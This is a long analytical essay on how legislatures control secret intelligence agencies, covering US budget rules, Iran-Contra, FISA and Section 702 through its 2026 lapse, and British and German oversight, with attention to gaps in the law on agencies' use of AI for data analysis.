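If the NSA decides during the year that it needs more money for the model than Congress approved, it can "reprogram" funds, which means moving them from one authorised activity to another. The new activity must have a higher priority, and the responsible official must notify the intelligence and appropriations committees of both chambers. Until 2010 the agency also had to show that the need was unforeseen. Congress then loosened that test, so the money now only has to support an emergent need, improve a programme's effectiveness or increase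 efficiency, which an agency could say of almost any AI project. Committees can object to a reprogramming, and agencies have good reason to listen because the same committees will decide on next year's request, but section 3094 requires only notice.

The section also does not change a general law that lets agencies buy goods and services from one another. The NSA could therefore pay a national laboratory to run a model on its behalf, and a committee reading the NSA's budget would see a payment to the laboratory.

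At the end of the year, auditors can check where the money went. The NSA's inspector general has the best access, while the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's own audit agency, has much less. The GAO has not regularly audited the CIA since the early 1960s, and a 2011 directive from the director of national intelligence generally keeps it away from intelligence collection, analysis and funding. Congress can still have the GAO audit some intelligence work. In August 2026 the Senate Intelligence Committee ordered an audit of how intelligence agencies help vet visa applications by Chinese students and researchers.

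The Pentagon failed every department-wide audit from the first, in 2018, through 2025. Even a clean audit of the NSA's project would mostly show that the agency paid the right supplier the right amount. An auditor would need a different kind of inquiry, and different skills, to find out whether the model worked or whether analysts had misused it.

### The CIA's certificates and a taxpayer's lawsuit

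Since the Central Intelligence Agency Act of 1949, the CIA has been able to spend money without regard to the laws that govern other federal spending (50 U.S.C. § 3510). For "confidential, extraordinary, or emergency" purposes, the director can account for the money by signing a certificate, which the government must accept as a sufficient voucher. The CIA could therefore pay an agent abroad or buy equipment through a front company without having to produce a receipt that revealed either.

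The U.S. Code's *General authorities* section on the CIA also lets the agency transfer money to and from other agencies, with the approval of the White House budget office. This helps hide the CIA's budget in other departments' accounts. Congress tightened the rules slightly in 2022 by requiring the director to tell the intelligence committees and the defence appropriators about any "novel and significant" expenditure within 30 days. The director decides what is novel and can notify them after the money is spent.

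William Richardson, a taxpayer, tried to challenge this secrecy in court. In 1967 he wrote to the Government Printing Office asking for the accounts that the Constitution requires. The Treasury sent him its ordinary statements, which omitted what the CIA spent. Richardson called them fraudulent and sued, arguing that the 1949 act violated the second half of the appropriations clause. A federal appeals court let him proceed, partly because he would struggle to challenge spending he knew nothing about.

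In *United States v. Richardson* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to four that Richardson had no standing, the legal right to bring the case, because he had not shown a direct injury of his own. Richardson said that without the accounts of secret spending he could not follow what Congress and the executive were doing or vote intelligently. Chief Justice Warren Burger, writing for the majority, answered that every other citizen had the same grievance.

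Burger accepted that if Richardson could not sue, perhaps nobody could. He took this as a sign that the Constitution left the matter to Congress and the voters. In a footnote, he added that the clause's history, though inconclusive, suggested that the framers meant to allow some secrecy, and that Congress had long decided how much detail agencies must publish. Justice Lewis Powell agreed with the result because he feared that unelected judges would supervise elected officials. But he conceded that the duty to publish accounts could be viewed as "the most democratic of limitations" on spending.

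The court never decided whether the 1949 act was constitutional. It advised dissatisfied citizens to vote for someone else, but that does little to help voters who don't know what the money bought. Burger also wrote that Congress could give taxpayers or citizens a right to sue, within constitutional limits, but Congress hasn't used that power to open the CIA's accounts.

### What the published totals conceal

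For most of the agencies' history, the government kept even total intelligence spending secret. It released figures for 1997 and 1998 and then stopped, and lawsuits to obtain others failed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Spending*. In 2007 Congress required the director of national intelligence to publish the amount appropriated each year for the National Intelligence Program, which pays for the CIA, the NSA and other agencies that serve policymakers. The Pentagon also publishes a total for the Military Intelligence Program, which supports military operations, although no statute requires it to, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

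| Fiscal year | National programme | Military programme | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $71.7 billion | $27.9 billion | $99.6 billion |
| 2024 | $76.5 billion | $29.8 billion | $106.3 billion |
| 2025 | $73.3 billion | $27.8 billion | $101.1 billion |
| 2026 | $78.1 billion | $30.9 billion | $109.0 billion |
| 2027 (requested) | $81.9 billion | $50.0 billion | $131.9 billion |

Congress can give intelligence agencies less money than they request. For fiscal year 2026, it appropriated $78.1 billion for the national intelligence programme (ExecutiveGov, *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence Appropriations*) and $31 billion for the military one (ExecutiveGov, *DOW Discloses $31B FY26 Military Intelligence Program Budget*). These totals were $3.8 billion and $2.7 billion less than requested, respectively. Outsiders cannot tell which projects lost money.

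For 2027, the Pentagon requested $50 billion for military intelligence, 62% more than it had received for 2026. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request* explained only that the sum matched the secretary's strategic priorities. The extra $19 billion might reflect spending on satellites, spending on AI, a change in accounting or all of these.

The two totals also leave out some spending. UA.News' *Pentagon announces US military intelligence budget of $30.9 billion*, citing Breaking Defense, noted that the military figure excludes some drone programmes whose main purpose is not intelligence. An AI model bought for general military use might be excluded for the same reason, even if intelligence analysts used it every day.

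The public has had one detailed look inside the budget. In August 2013 Barton Gellman and Greg Miller reported in *The Washington Post* on the classified request for fiscal 2013, which Snowden had leaked. The director had already announced the $52.6 billion total in February 2012, but the breakdown was new. The CIA requested nearly $15 billion and the NSA almost $11 billion. A $652 million project, GENIE, planted spying software in foreign computer networks. Another paid American telecommunications companies $278 million for access to their network traffic. Further reporting based on the request described a project, costing about $250 million a year, through which the NSA secretly influenced the design of commercial products to make them easier to spy on.

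Any of these budget lines could have started a public debate that the overall total could not. An American software company might well have objected if it had known that the NSA was weakening commercial products. But Clapper argued that foreign spies could use such budgets to work out American priorities, capabilities and methods. He had a point about the project descriptions, and the *Post* published only part of the document after consulting officials. His argument is much weaker for each agency's total, from which a foreign spy could learn little about how any operation worked.

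### Britain and Germany

Britain pays for MI5, MI6 and GCHQ through a single budget, the Single Intelligence Account. Parliament can read a combined financial statement and votes on the total, but not on how much each agency gets or what for. The Commons could in theory refuse the money, but it has not rejected a government spending estimate since 1919. Congress can cut a single secret project, but British legislators have no comparable habit or procedure.

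Britain does better on audit. The National Audit Office, which works for Parliament, audits each agency's accounts, with limited restrictions to protect sources and the most sensitive operations. The accounts stay secret, but the chair of the Commons Public Accounts Committee can see them. Auditors have sometimes reported publicly. In 2003 they revealed that GCHQ's estimate for moving its computer systems to a new headquarters had risen from around £40 million to £450 million before officials scaled the plan back, and they did so without exposing anything about what the computers were for.

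In Germany, a small confidential committee, the Vertrauensgremium, examines and approves the intelligence services' secret spending plans. The Bundestag elects the members from its budget committee. The public budget shows a total for each service. The Federal Court of Audit reports its findings on the services to the Vertrauensgremium and to the Parliamentary Control Panel, so the legislators who approve the money can learn how the services spent it, while the rest of the Bundestag has to rely on them.

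### The Boland amendments

American control over secret spending faced its hardest test in the 1980s, when the Reagan administration was using the CIA to arm the Contras, rebels fighting the left-wing government of Nicaragua. Edward Boland, the Democrat who chaired the House intelligence committee, first limited this aid in a classified annex. In December 1982 Congress made the limit public law, barring the CIA and the Pentagon from spending money "for the purpose of overthrowing" the Nicaraguan government.

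The administration said it only wanted to stop Nicaragua from sending weapons to rebels in El Salvador, and carried on. A limit that depended on the government's purpose was easy to evade, because the government could choose how to describe that purpose. A year later Congress instead capped the funding at $24 million. In early 1984 the CIA helped to mine Nicaragua's harbours without properly informing the Senate committee, and even Barry Goldwater, its Republican chairman, protested angrily.

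In October 1984 Congress passed an amendment that barred the CIA, the Pentagon and any other "agency or entity" involved in intelligence from spending money to support the Contras' military operations "directly or indirectly". The CIA largely withdrew. But Reagan had told his aides to keep the Contras together, and the staff of the National Security Council, his foreign policy office in the White House, took over. Oliver North, a Marine officer on that staff, arranged weapons, supply flights and funding.

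The Contras received money that Congress had not appropriated. Saudi Arabia gave them $32 million in 1984 and 1985, more than Congress's last annual grant. Taiwan and private American donors also contributed. North's network sold American missiles to Iran and spent at least $3.8 million of the profit on the Contras.

A lawyer for the president's intelligence oversight board concluded that the amendment didn't cover the National Security Council staff, because they were not an "entity" involved in intelligence. Some Republicans in Congress, including Dick Cheney, also argued that Congress could not use its control of money to take over foreign policy from the president. The majority of the congressional investigators replied that this control would mean very little if a president could pay for a forbidden policy with foreign gifts. The majority's argument was stronger, because North's profits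 came from selling weapons that belonged to the US government. Officials also hid the operation from Congress. Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, denied in 1985 that his staff were helping the Contras raise money, and North misled the House intelligence committee in 1986.

The scheme became public in late 1986. In October Nicaraguan soldiers shot down a supply plane and captured an American crewman, and in November a Lebanese magazine revealed the arms sales to Iran. Congress held televised hearings the next summer. An independent prosecutor charged 14 people, of whom 11 pleaded guilty or were convicted. Appeals courts overturned the convictions of North and John Poindexter, McFarlane's successor, because their testimony to Congress under immunity might have influenced the trials. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush pardoned six others. The Boland amendments had no criminal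 penalty, and the prosecutor won his cases mainly on charges such as lying to Congress and obstructing its inquiries.

Congress later closed some of the gaps. Rules it added to section 3094 in 1991 bar every government department and entity from spending money on covert action without a formal presidential finding. An intelligence agency may spend money from outside the federal budget only on activities it reports to Congress, under procedures agreed with the intelligence committees. But these rules don't stop officials from asking a foreign government to pay someone directly. An earlier version of the 1991 bill would have counted such a request as covert action, but President George H. W. Bush vetoed it in 1990.

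### Total Information Awareness

A later test also involved Poindexter, who in 2002 ran an office at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that was developing Total Information Awareness. He wanted software that could search enormous collections of records, such as travel bookings, card payments and phone calls, for patterns that might reveal terrorists. After newspapers described the project that November, critics from both parties objected that it would treat every American as a suspect. The Pentagon renamed it Terrorism Information Awareness, but this persuaded few of the critics.

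Many members of Congress found the programme frightening, and Wyden led the opposition in the Senate. Congress used its control of money quickly and in public. In February 2003 it restricted the programme and demanded a report, and that September it barred further spending on Terrorism Information Awareness in the defence appropriations act for 2004. DARPA closed Poindexter's office after he had resigned.

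But the same section of the act made an exception that let intelligence agencies pay for counterterrorism "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools" described in a classified annex. Congress allowed these tools to be used only in operations abroad or against people who were not American citizens. *TIA Lives On*, a 2006 article by Shane Harris in *National Journal*, reported that two main parts of the research had moved to an intelligence research office housed at the NSA. They had new names, Basketball and Topsail, and kept some of the same contractors. When Wyden asked about such transfers at a public hearing the month the article appeared, Michael Hayden, then deputy director of national intelligence, said he would answer in closed session.

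This case is less clearly a breach than Iran-Contra, because the legislators who wrote the annex had evidently decided to save part of the work, and the transfer may have been lawful. But most people who heard that Congress had ended the programme could not have known about the exception. A ban on one named AI model would have a similar weakness, since an agency could switch to a rival's model. Some uses may also cost too little to appear as a budget line. A ban on a use of AI, whatever the product, would be harder to evade but also harder to enforce.

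Congress's budget process did not expose either story. The public learned about the secret Contra supply flights because a plane crashed, and about Basketball and Topsail because a reporter found people willing to talk. Defenders of budget control can fairly reply that Iran-Contra ended careers, produced criminal convictions and led to better law. The cuts also mostly stopped the CIA from running the Contra war, which pushed officials into the risky improvisation that exposed them, and they kept DARPA from building Poindexter's full system. Without the Boland amendments, investigators would have had much less to accuse North of.

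## What can the law forbid an agency to do?

The Boland amendments limited what agencies could spend. Legislatures can also restrict the conduct itself, whatever the source of the money, in four main ways. A ban bars an agency from a whole field of activity. A prior-approval rule requires the agency to persuade a judge before it acts. A rule on covert action requires the president to take responsibility for it in writing. A sunset clause ends a power on a set date unless the legislature renews it.

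### A ban on a field of activity

The National Security Act of 1947 created the CIA and denied it police, subpoena and law enforcement powers, along with any "internal security functions". Some members of Congress had feared an American secret police. The ban is easy to apply in plain cases because it depends on the kind of work, whatever the motive. The CIA has to leave the arrest of a suspected spy in Chicago to the FBI, however dangerous the spy may be.

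A ban is harder to apply to cases near its boundary. The act did not define internal security, and it also told the CIA's director to protect intelligence sources and methods, which the agency took as permission for some work inside the United States. From 1967 to 1974, its Operation CHAOS looked for foreign influence on the American anti-war movement. That search could be described as foreign intelligence, but the CIA compiled files on about 7,200 Americans and an index of more than 300,000 people and organisations. A commission led by Vice President Nelson Rockefeller concluded in 1975 that parts of the operation had exceeded the CIA's legal authority. The ban had no criminal penalty, and prosecutors charged nobody.

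A ban of this kind still applies when technology changes. The 1947 act would forbid the CIA from using an AI model to police Americans as plainly as it forbids a human officer from doing the same work. But the ban covers only the CIA, so it would not stop the FBI or the Department of Homeland Security from running the same model.

### Approval by a judge

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 generally requires a court order before the government wiretaps a suspected spy or terrorist inside the United States. Congress passed it after the 1975 Senate inquiry showed that presidents of both parties had allowed wiretaps on activists, journalists and political opponents.

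To tap an American's phone for foreign intelligence, the FBI must apply to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. Its agents set out the facts, a senior official certifies that gathering foreign intelligence is a significant purpose of the tap, and the attorney general approves the application. A judge then decides whether there is probable cause to believe that the target is an agent of a foreign power, and reviews the rules for discarding irrelevant information about Americans. The order lasts up to 90 days. In an emergency, the attorney general can authorize the tap immediately but must apply to the court within seven days.

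The judge usually hears only from the government, and most targets never learn of the order. In its first two decades the court refused almost none of the thousands of applications it received. Critics called it a rubber stamp, while its defenders said that government lawyers fixed or dropped weak applications before a judge could refuse them. The court does miss errors. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in the FBI's applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign. But the pseudonymous newsletter writer Locke Step points out in *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill* that the inspector general could count the errors because the FBI had to put its case in writing.

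In Britain, an intelligence agency that wants to intercept someone's calls needs approval from both a minister and a judge, an arrangement known as the double lock. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the agency applies to a secretary of state, who must decide that the warrant is necessary and proportionate. A judicial commissioner, a serving or retired senior judge, reviews that decision, and the warrant normally takes effect only if the commissioner approves it. The same procedure covers hacking and bulk collection of communications. In urgent cases the minister can issue the warrant before the review, but the commissioner must then decide within three working days whether to approve it and, after a refusal, can order the agency to destroy what it has gathered.

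Commissioners use the principles of judicial review, so they mostly ask whether the minister's decision was lawful and reasonable. They also depend on what the agency tells them. In 2019 the head commissioner, Adrian Fulford, found that MI5 had failed to control how its staff copied, stored and deleted intercepted material. Judges had approved warrants on assurances that MI5 followed the rules. In January 2023 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about the agencies, ruled that MI5 had acted unlawfully for years. The commissioners had not discovered the problem through the double lock because they were checking applications, and the failure was in MI5's computer systems.

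### A president's signature

Before 1974, a president could approve a covert action informally and later deny knowing about it. Congress then introduced the presidential finding. The president can still approve almost any operation abroad, but would find it much harder to blame subordinates if the operation went wrong.

Officials in the Reagan administration found ways around this too. In November 1985 the CIA helped to ship missiles to Iran without a finding. When the agency's lawyers and deputy director objected, Reagan signed a finding in December that approved the shipment after the fact. Poindexter kept the only signed copy and destroyed it a year later, when the arms sales became public. In another finding, in January 1986, Reagan told the CIA's director not to notify Congress.

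The 1991 reforms banned retroactive findings and made clear that a finding can't authorise anyone to break the Constitution or a federal statute. They also banned covert action intended to influence American politics, public opinion or media. An agency that used an AI model to write secret propaganda for American voters would therefore break the law even if the president had signed a finding.

### The surveillance programme of 2001 to 2007

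Congress meant the 1978 surveillance act to prevent officials from bypassing the court. The act and the ordinary criminal wiretap laws were to be the "exclusive means" of electronic surveillance in the United States, and an official who went outside them could spend up to five years in prison. Even after Congress declared war, the president could wiretap without court orders for only 15 days, long enough to ask for a new law.

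On 4 October 2001, three weeks after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush secretly ordered the NSA to conduct surveillance without the court's approval. The NSA intercepted international calls and emails if it believed one party had links to al-Qaeda, even when the other was in the United States. It also collected phone and internet records in bulk. Bush renewed the order roughly every 45 days.

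The legal case depended heavily on John Yoo, who worked in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The rest of the executive branch normally treats that office's opinions as binding. In November 2001 Yoo wrote that the surveillance act could not restrict the president's constitutional power to gather intelligence in wartime. Five inspectors general reported in 2009 that he had not discussed the 15-day rule or the Supreme Court's leading decision on presidents who defy Congress. Few people could have pointed out these omissions to him, because the head of his own office did not know about the programme and Vice President Dick Cheney's lawyer, David Addington, refused to let the NSA's lawyers read the opinion.

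The White House briefed only a few leaders in Congress on the programme. In July 2003 Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, told Cheney in a handwritten letter that he could not evaluate it because he could not consult his staff or a lawyer. The surveillance court's presiding judge knew about the programme from early 2002, but most of the other judges did not.

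The first serious resistance came when new lawyers at the Justice Department read Yoo's work. Jack Goldsmith, who took over the Office of Legal Counsel in October 2003, concluded that parts of the programme had no sound legal basis. In March 2004, while Attorney General John Ashcroft was in hospital, his deputy, James Comey, refused to approve the next renewal. On the evening of 10 March two senior White House officials, Alberto Gonzales and Andrew Card, went to Ashcroft's hospital room to get his signature, but he also refused. Bush renewed the programme the next day without the department's approval.

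Comey, the FBI director Robert Mueller and several others prepared to resign, and Bush backed down. He stopped the bulk collection of internet records, though it resumed that July after the surveillance court approved it under a different part of the law. The interception of calls and emails continued on the new theory that Congress had implicitly permitted it in September 2001 by authorising force against al-Qaeda.

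The public still did not know about the programme. James Risen and Eric Lichtblau of *The New York Times* had the story in late 2004, but officials argued that publishing it would alert terrorists, and the paper's editors held it for more than a year. The paper published it on 16 December 2005, shortly before Risen was due to reveal the programme in a book. Bush confirmed the interception the next day and defended it as lawful.

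A federal judge ruled in August 2006 that the programme was illegal. An appeals court dismissed the case the following year because the plaintiffs could not show that the NSA had intercepted their communications. A similar obstacle had stopped Richardson's lawsuit over the CIA's accounts. In January 2007 the administration put the interception under court orders, but later asked Congress for more freedom than the judges would allow. Congress passed a temporary law that August and the FISA Amendments Act in July 2008. The 2008 act authorised much of the interception that Bush had ordered in secret and shielded telephone companies from lawsuits over their help. It also repeated the rule on exclusive means, adding that only an explicit statute could create an exception. Prosecutors charged no official over the programme. The inspectors general found that many of the intelligence officials they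 interviewed thought the programme useful, but most had trouble naming specific cases in which it had contributed to a success against terrorism.

The prohibition in the 1978 act was about as clear as a prohibition can be. It failed because a few officials decided in secret what it meant, while the public and most of Congress believed its plain meaning still applied. Courts can also interpret laws in secret, as the surveillance court did when it later accepted that a power to obtain "relevant" business records covered almost every American's phone records.

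Publishing the president's legal theory would not have shown terrorists which cables the NSA tapped. Congress has since tried to make at least the surveillance court's reasoning public. In 2015 it required the government to review the court's significant opinions for publication, and in 2024 it set a 180-day deadline for the review.

### Section 702 and its expiry date

The 2008 act had a sunset clause. Its main provision, Section 702, let agencies collect the communications of foreigners outside the United States from American companies without a warrant for each target. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence must get the surveillance court's approval every year, as the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement for Certain FISA 702* (2026) explains. The judges review the categories of intelligence sought and the rules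 for choosing targets, searching the results and protecting Americans' information. Analysts then pick the targets themselves, nearly 350,000 a year according to KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan for controversial spy* (2026). The Office of the Director of National Intelligence reported that the court rejected a certification for intelligence on drug trafficking in February 2025 and approved a new one that April.

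Grayer's CNN guide, *FISA* (2026), describes how the government can compel phone and internet companies to hand over messages and give access to the "backbone" of the internet. If a target writes to an American, the American's side of the exchange goes into the same database as the target's, and FBI agents can search it for the American's name or email address without a warrant.

Supporters of these searches say that the government may look at messages it has already collected lawfully. Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the NSA, told Congress in January 2026 that requiring a separate warrant would be a mistake in matters as important as terrorism or espionage. Opponents reply that the Constitution protects Americans' messages however the government obtained them. A federal court in New York supported the argument for a warrant in December 2024, but the surveillance court has rejected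 it, according to Brookings.

Congress has renewed the provision several times, each time with a new expiry date, and has generally amended it when doing so (Congressional Research Service, *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act*). In 2018, for example, it required written rules for searches. The deadlines also helped to make secret information public. In July 2012, with a renewal due that year, the intelligence director's office let Wyden reveal that the surveillance court had found some collection unconstitutional on at least one occasion. In 2023, with another deadline approaching, the government released an opinion that described more than 278,000 improper FBI searches. The FBI had looked up people arrested at racial justice protests, suspects in the Capitol riot and 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign.

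The 2024 renewal made 56 changes, according to CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit*. It required prior approval, a written justification and a record for FBI searches for Americans' information. A proposal to require a warrant failed in the House in a 212–212 tie (Newsmax's *Trump Signs 10-Day FISA Fix After House GOP Revolt* (2026)). Congress set the next expiry for April 2026.

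### A secret ruling and a lapse

Trump wanted to extend FISA for 18 months without amendments, but some Republicans held out for a warrant requirement, and Congress passed two short extensions instead. On 17 March 2026 the surveillance court had approved another year of collection in a classified opinion. Wyden agreed to support the second extension, which lasted 45 days, in return for a letter from the Senate intelligence committee's leaders asking the administration to publish the opinion within 15 days, according to Nextgov/FCW's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026).

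The administration did not publish the opinion. Wyden (2026) wrote to other senators that it described "serious abuses", and left a classified letter about them in a secure Senate office. The legal deadline for publishing the opinion or an unclassified summary passed on 13 September, as IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* reported. On 24 November EPIC, a privacy group, sued for the opinion under the Freedom of Information Act.

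Press reports give a rough account of the court's objection. Analysts had run broad searches, which the 2024 rules on Americans did not cover, and then filtered the results down to one American's messages. The court held that this filtering was itself a search of that American and ordered the agencies to rebuild the filters. *The New York Times* reported that the Justice Department later appealed. The Brennan Center, a legal institute that favours tighter limits, wrote in a summary for legislators that the NSA and the CIA reportedly use similar tools.

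If staff did not record filtered searches, the official figures are unreliable. The FBI told Congress that its searches for Americans' data rose about 35% in 2025, to 7,413 (Nextgov/FCW, *FBI queries of Americans' data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025*, 2026). A government fact sheet issued eight days after the ruling put the FBI's compliance with the rules at 98.9%. But *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, an article republished in Homeland Security News Wire, pointed out that auditors can't check a search nobody logged.

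Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, a day after the House voted 218 to 198 against another short extension. Democrats had refused to support one because Trump had chosen Pulte to run the intelligence director's office, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring due to inaction*.

The collection continued. The law's transition rules keep existing orders in force until they expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal*, so the March approval is valid until 17 March 2027. Companies that refuse to cooperate risk a fine of $250,000 a day (KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026)). Yahoo refused during a similar gap in 2008 and lost in the surveillance court, the Brennan Center noted. In November 2026 Clayton, the intelligence director, told a hearing that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of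 communications collected (Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*). He still wanted a prompt renewal in case companies stopped complying.

The sunset clause may also have removed a safeguard, because it repealed all of Title VII of the surveillance act, including the rule that agencies need a court order to spy on an American abroad. Before 2008, agencies needed only the attorney general's approval, under an executive order that remains in force. Legislators who write a sunset clause should therefore check that the protections do not expire with the power.

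Supporters of Section 702 spent the autumn trying to renew it before the new Congress meets. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, proposed adding it to the annual defence authorisation act (Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Himes, the incoming Democratic chair of the House intelligence committee, also wanted to act quickly, because he expected "a very different 702" if Congress waited until 2027. Wyden opposed any renewal without major reforms and said he had never felt so close to getting them (Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). Trump said he would oppose renewal unless his elections bill passed with it. On 3 December, with Section 702 still expired, Senate majority leader John Thune began the process for a Senate vote on a large year-end bill that could include the defence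 act, but its text was not yet public (Richman (2026), in *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*).

Sunset clauses help the side that wants change, because the executive loses a power if Congress does nothing. Wyden could never have bargained for the March opinion if the law had been permanent. But he got only a request for its release, and the administration has so far ignored both that request and the statutory deadline without penalty. The nine months left on the court's approval also made it easier to wait. If Congress renews Section 702 inside a bill that has to pass, most members will never vote separately on whether the FBI needs a warrant.

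### Germany's rule for spying on foreigners

American surveillance law mostly protects Americans and people in the United States. In May 2020 Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that German agencies must respect the privacy of communications and the freedom of the press even when they spy on foreigners abroad. Foreign journalists and Reporters Without Borders had challenged the law governing the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service.

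The BND had relied on its own strained legal interpretations. After Snowden's leaks, a Bundestag inquiry heard about its "space theory" that German law didn't apply to messages the BND took from satellites because it had collected them in space. The court ruled out such arguments by holding that basic rights bind German authorities wherever they act. It accepted that the BND could monitor foreign communications without suspecting a particular person, but demanded tighter limits and continuous independent oversight. It gave the Bundestag until the end of 2021 to replace the law.

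The Independent Control Council began work in January 2022. Its six judicial members must have been judges at one of two top federal courts. The Parliamentary Control Panel elects them for 12 years. They review the BND's main foreign surveillance measures before these start, and their decisions bind the service. A separate group of officials inspects how the BND handles the data afterwards. In Britain, MI5's problem went unnoticed at that stage. The council still works in secret, and nobody argues before it on behalf of the people under surveillance.

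### Analysis by AI in current law

These laws mainly regulate how an agency collects information, whom it targets and what it does covertly abroad. They place far fewer limits on what it may work out from information it already has. Section 702 had the most relevant rules because it covered searches, but it defined a query as the use of "one or more terms" to retrieve communications. An analyst who types an American's name has clearly made a query. If an AI model instead reads a million stored messages and lists everyone who seems to be planning a protest, the list might include the same American, although nobody typed a name. Government lawyers could argue in a classified opinion that this was not a query. The surveillance court's ruling on filters suggests that its judges might disagree, but that ruling is secret and the government has appealed against it.

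The gap is wider for data that agencies buy. Senator Ron Wyden's office says current law does not protect against feeding purchased location data into AI systems for mass surveillance, and that the FBI's director has admitted buying such data about Americans. Wyden supports a bill that would restrict these purchases. The Consumer Federation of America and other campaign groups warned the House that AI would make privacy violations harder to detect and easier to scale. Wyden and these groups are campaigning for new limits, but the gap is visible in the statutes themselves.

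Congress has started to legislate on AI in defence and intelligence, mostly on how agencies buy, test and manage it. The defence authorisation act that Trump signed in December 2025 requires the Pentagon to create a team to assess AI models, and generally bars models made by the Chinese company DeepSeek from Pentagon systems. The same law includes the intelligence authorisation act for 2026, which has provisions on how intelligence agencies develop and use AI. None of these provisions appears to require an agency to get a judge's permission before it analyses Americans' data with a model. AI companies have tried to set some limits of their own by contract.

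In 2024 Britain loosened one of its rules on agencies' use of personal data, partly because of AI. The agencies wanted to train machine learning systems on large sets of personal data, and complained that they needed a full warrant even for material that was already public. An amending act created a lighter procedure for data in which people have little or no reasonable expectation of privacy. A judicial commissioner can approve a whole category of such data, and the agency can then add new sets to it without going back to a judge each time.

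Germany's Constitutional Court has gone furthest in requiring separate legal limits on data analysis. In February 2023 it struck down state laws in Hesse and Hamburg that let police run automated analysis across their databases. The court held that such analysis can intrude on people's rights beyond the original collection of their data, because it can produce new knowledge about them. It also held that self-learning systems need particular safeguards. The judgment concerned the police, and the Bundestag has not yet written an equivalent rule for the BND's use of AI.

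## What does press exposure change?

Most news stories about secret agencies change no law, but many of the laws that restrict these agencies followed press reports. Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act after newspapers reported domestic spying by the CIA, and the Bundestag investigated German surveillance after Snowden's leaks.

### From a leak to a reform

First, an insider has to talk to a reporter or give them a document. The reporter then checks the information with other people who know about the programme, and usually with the agency itself. If editors publish, the story has to anger enough voters, companies or foreign allies for a legislature or watchdog to open an inquiry. Investigators can then demand files that the reporter never saw. If they confirm the story, legislators may change the law, or officials may lose their jobs.

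Any of these steps can fail. A source may decide that the risk of prison is too great. Editors may agree to delay publication, as *The New York Times* did for over a year with its 2005 surveillance report. A well-supported story may get little attention if it appears during a war or an election campaign. A committee run by the president's party may decline to investigate, and Congress may respond by legalising what the agency did.

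The NSA's telephone records programme shows how much proof matters. In May 2006 *USA Today*, citing unnamed sources, reported that the agency was building a database of Americans' phone calls. Officials would not confirm it. Two of the three companies named in the story denied supplying records under contract, and the paper then said it could not establish that they had. The story was right about the database, but Congress did nothing to stop the collection. Seven years later Snowden leaked a court order for the same kind of records, and officials confirmed the programme within a day.

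### Hersh and the inquiries of 1975

In May 1973 James Schlesinger, then the CIA's director, ordered his staff to report anything the agency had done that might have broken its charter. Their answers filled almost 700 pages, which insiders called the "family jewels". Seymour Hersh, a reporter at *The New York Times*, learned about the agency's domestic operations and presented his findings to Schlesinger's successor, William Colby, on 20 December 1974. Colby disputed the scale but confirmed enough for the paper to publish.

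Two days later Hersh (1974) reported that a special CIA unit had kept files on at least 10,000 Americans. He also wrote that Schlesinger's check had found evidence of dozens of other illegal activities since the 1950s, including break-ins and mail opening. Some rival journalists were sceptical because Hersh named so few sources. President Gerald Ford tried to contain the affair by appointing the Rockefeller Commission on 4 January 1975. Later that month he let slip to the *Times*' editors that the CIA's secrets included assassination plots. The editors treated the remark as off the record, but Daniel Schorr of CBS heard about it and broadcast the story in February.

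By then the Senate had voted 82 to 4 for its own inquiry, led by Frank Church, an Idaho Democrat. The vote was a sharp change from the Senate's earlier attitude. *Church Committee Created*, a Senate history, recounts that Senator John Stennis once said "I don't want to know" to cut short an offer of details about a secret operation.

The House inquiry's first chairman, Lucien Nedzi, lost the confidence of fellow Democrats when they learned that the CIA had briefed him on the family jewels in 1973. Nedzi, who was responsible for overseeing the agency, had known the secret for more than a year before Hersh published it, and no inquiry had followed. In July 1975 the House replaced his committee with one under Otis Pike. *Looking for a Rogue Elephant*, Haines's article in the CIA's own journal, describes the Pike committee's work.

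The Church Committee found abuses well beyond those in Hersh's story. The CIA had opened nearly 250,000 letters between 1953 and 1973. The NSA had obtained copies of millions of telegrams from three American companies. The FBI had run a long campaign to disrupt lawful political groups, and sent Martin Luther King an anonymous letter that he took as urging him to kill himself. The committee also found evidence of at least eight CIA plots to kill Fidel Castro. It blamed presidents of both parties for demanding some of these operations, and Congress for not asking questions.

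Pike's committee looked more at whether the agencies were effective. It criticised their failure to warn of the 1973 Arab attack on Israel and of several other crises, and concluded that intelligence cost three or four times what Congress had been told. It also found that the CIA mostly did what presidents ordered. In January 1976 the House voted 246 to 124 to withhold the report until the president had cleared it. Schorr obtained a copy and gave it to *The Village Voice*, a New York weekly, which published much of it. The House investigated Schorr, who refused to name his source, and CBS suspended him.

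The reforms were substantial. Ford banned political assassination in February 1976, and his attorney general restricted the FBI's domestic investigations soon afterwards. Both chambers created permanent intelligence committees, and Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 1978. Within days of Hersh's story, Colby had also forced out James Angleton, whose counterintelligence staff had run much of the domestic spying. Ford dismissed Colby the following November.

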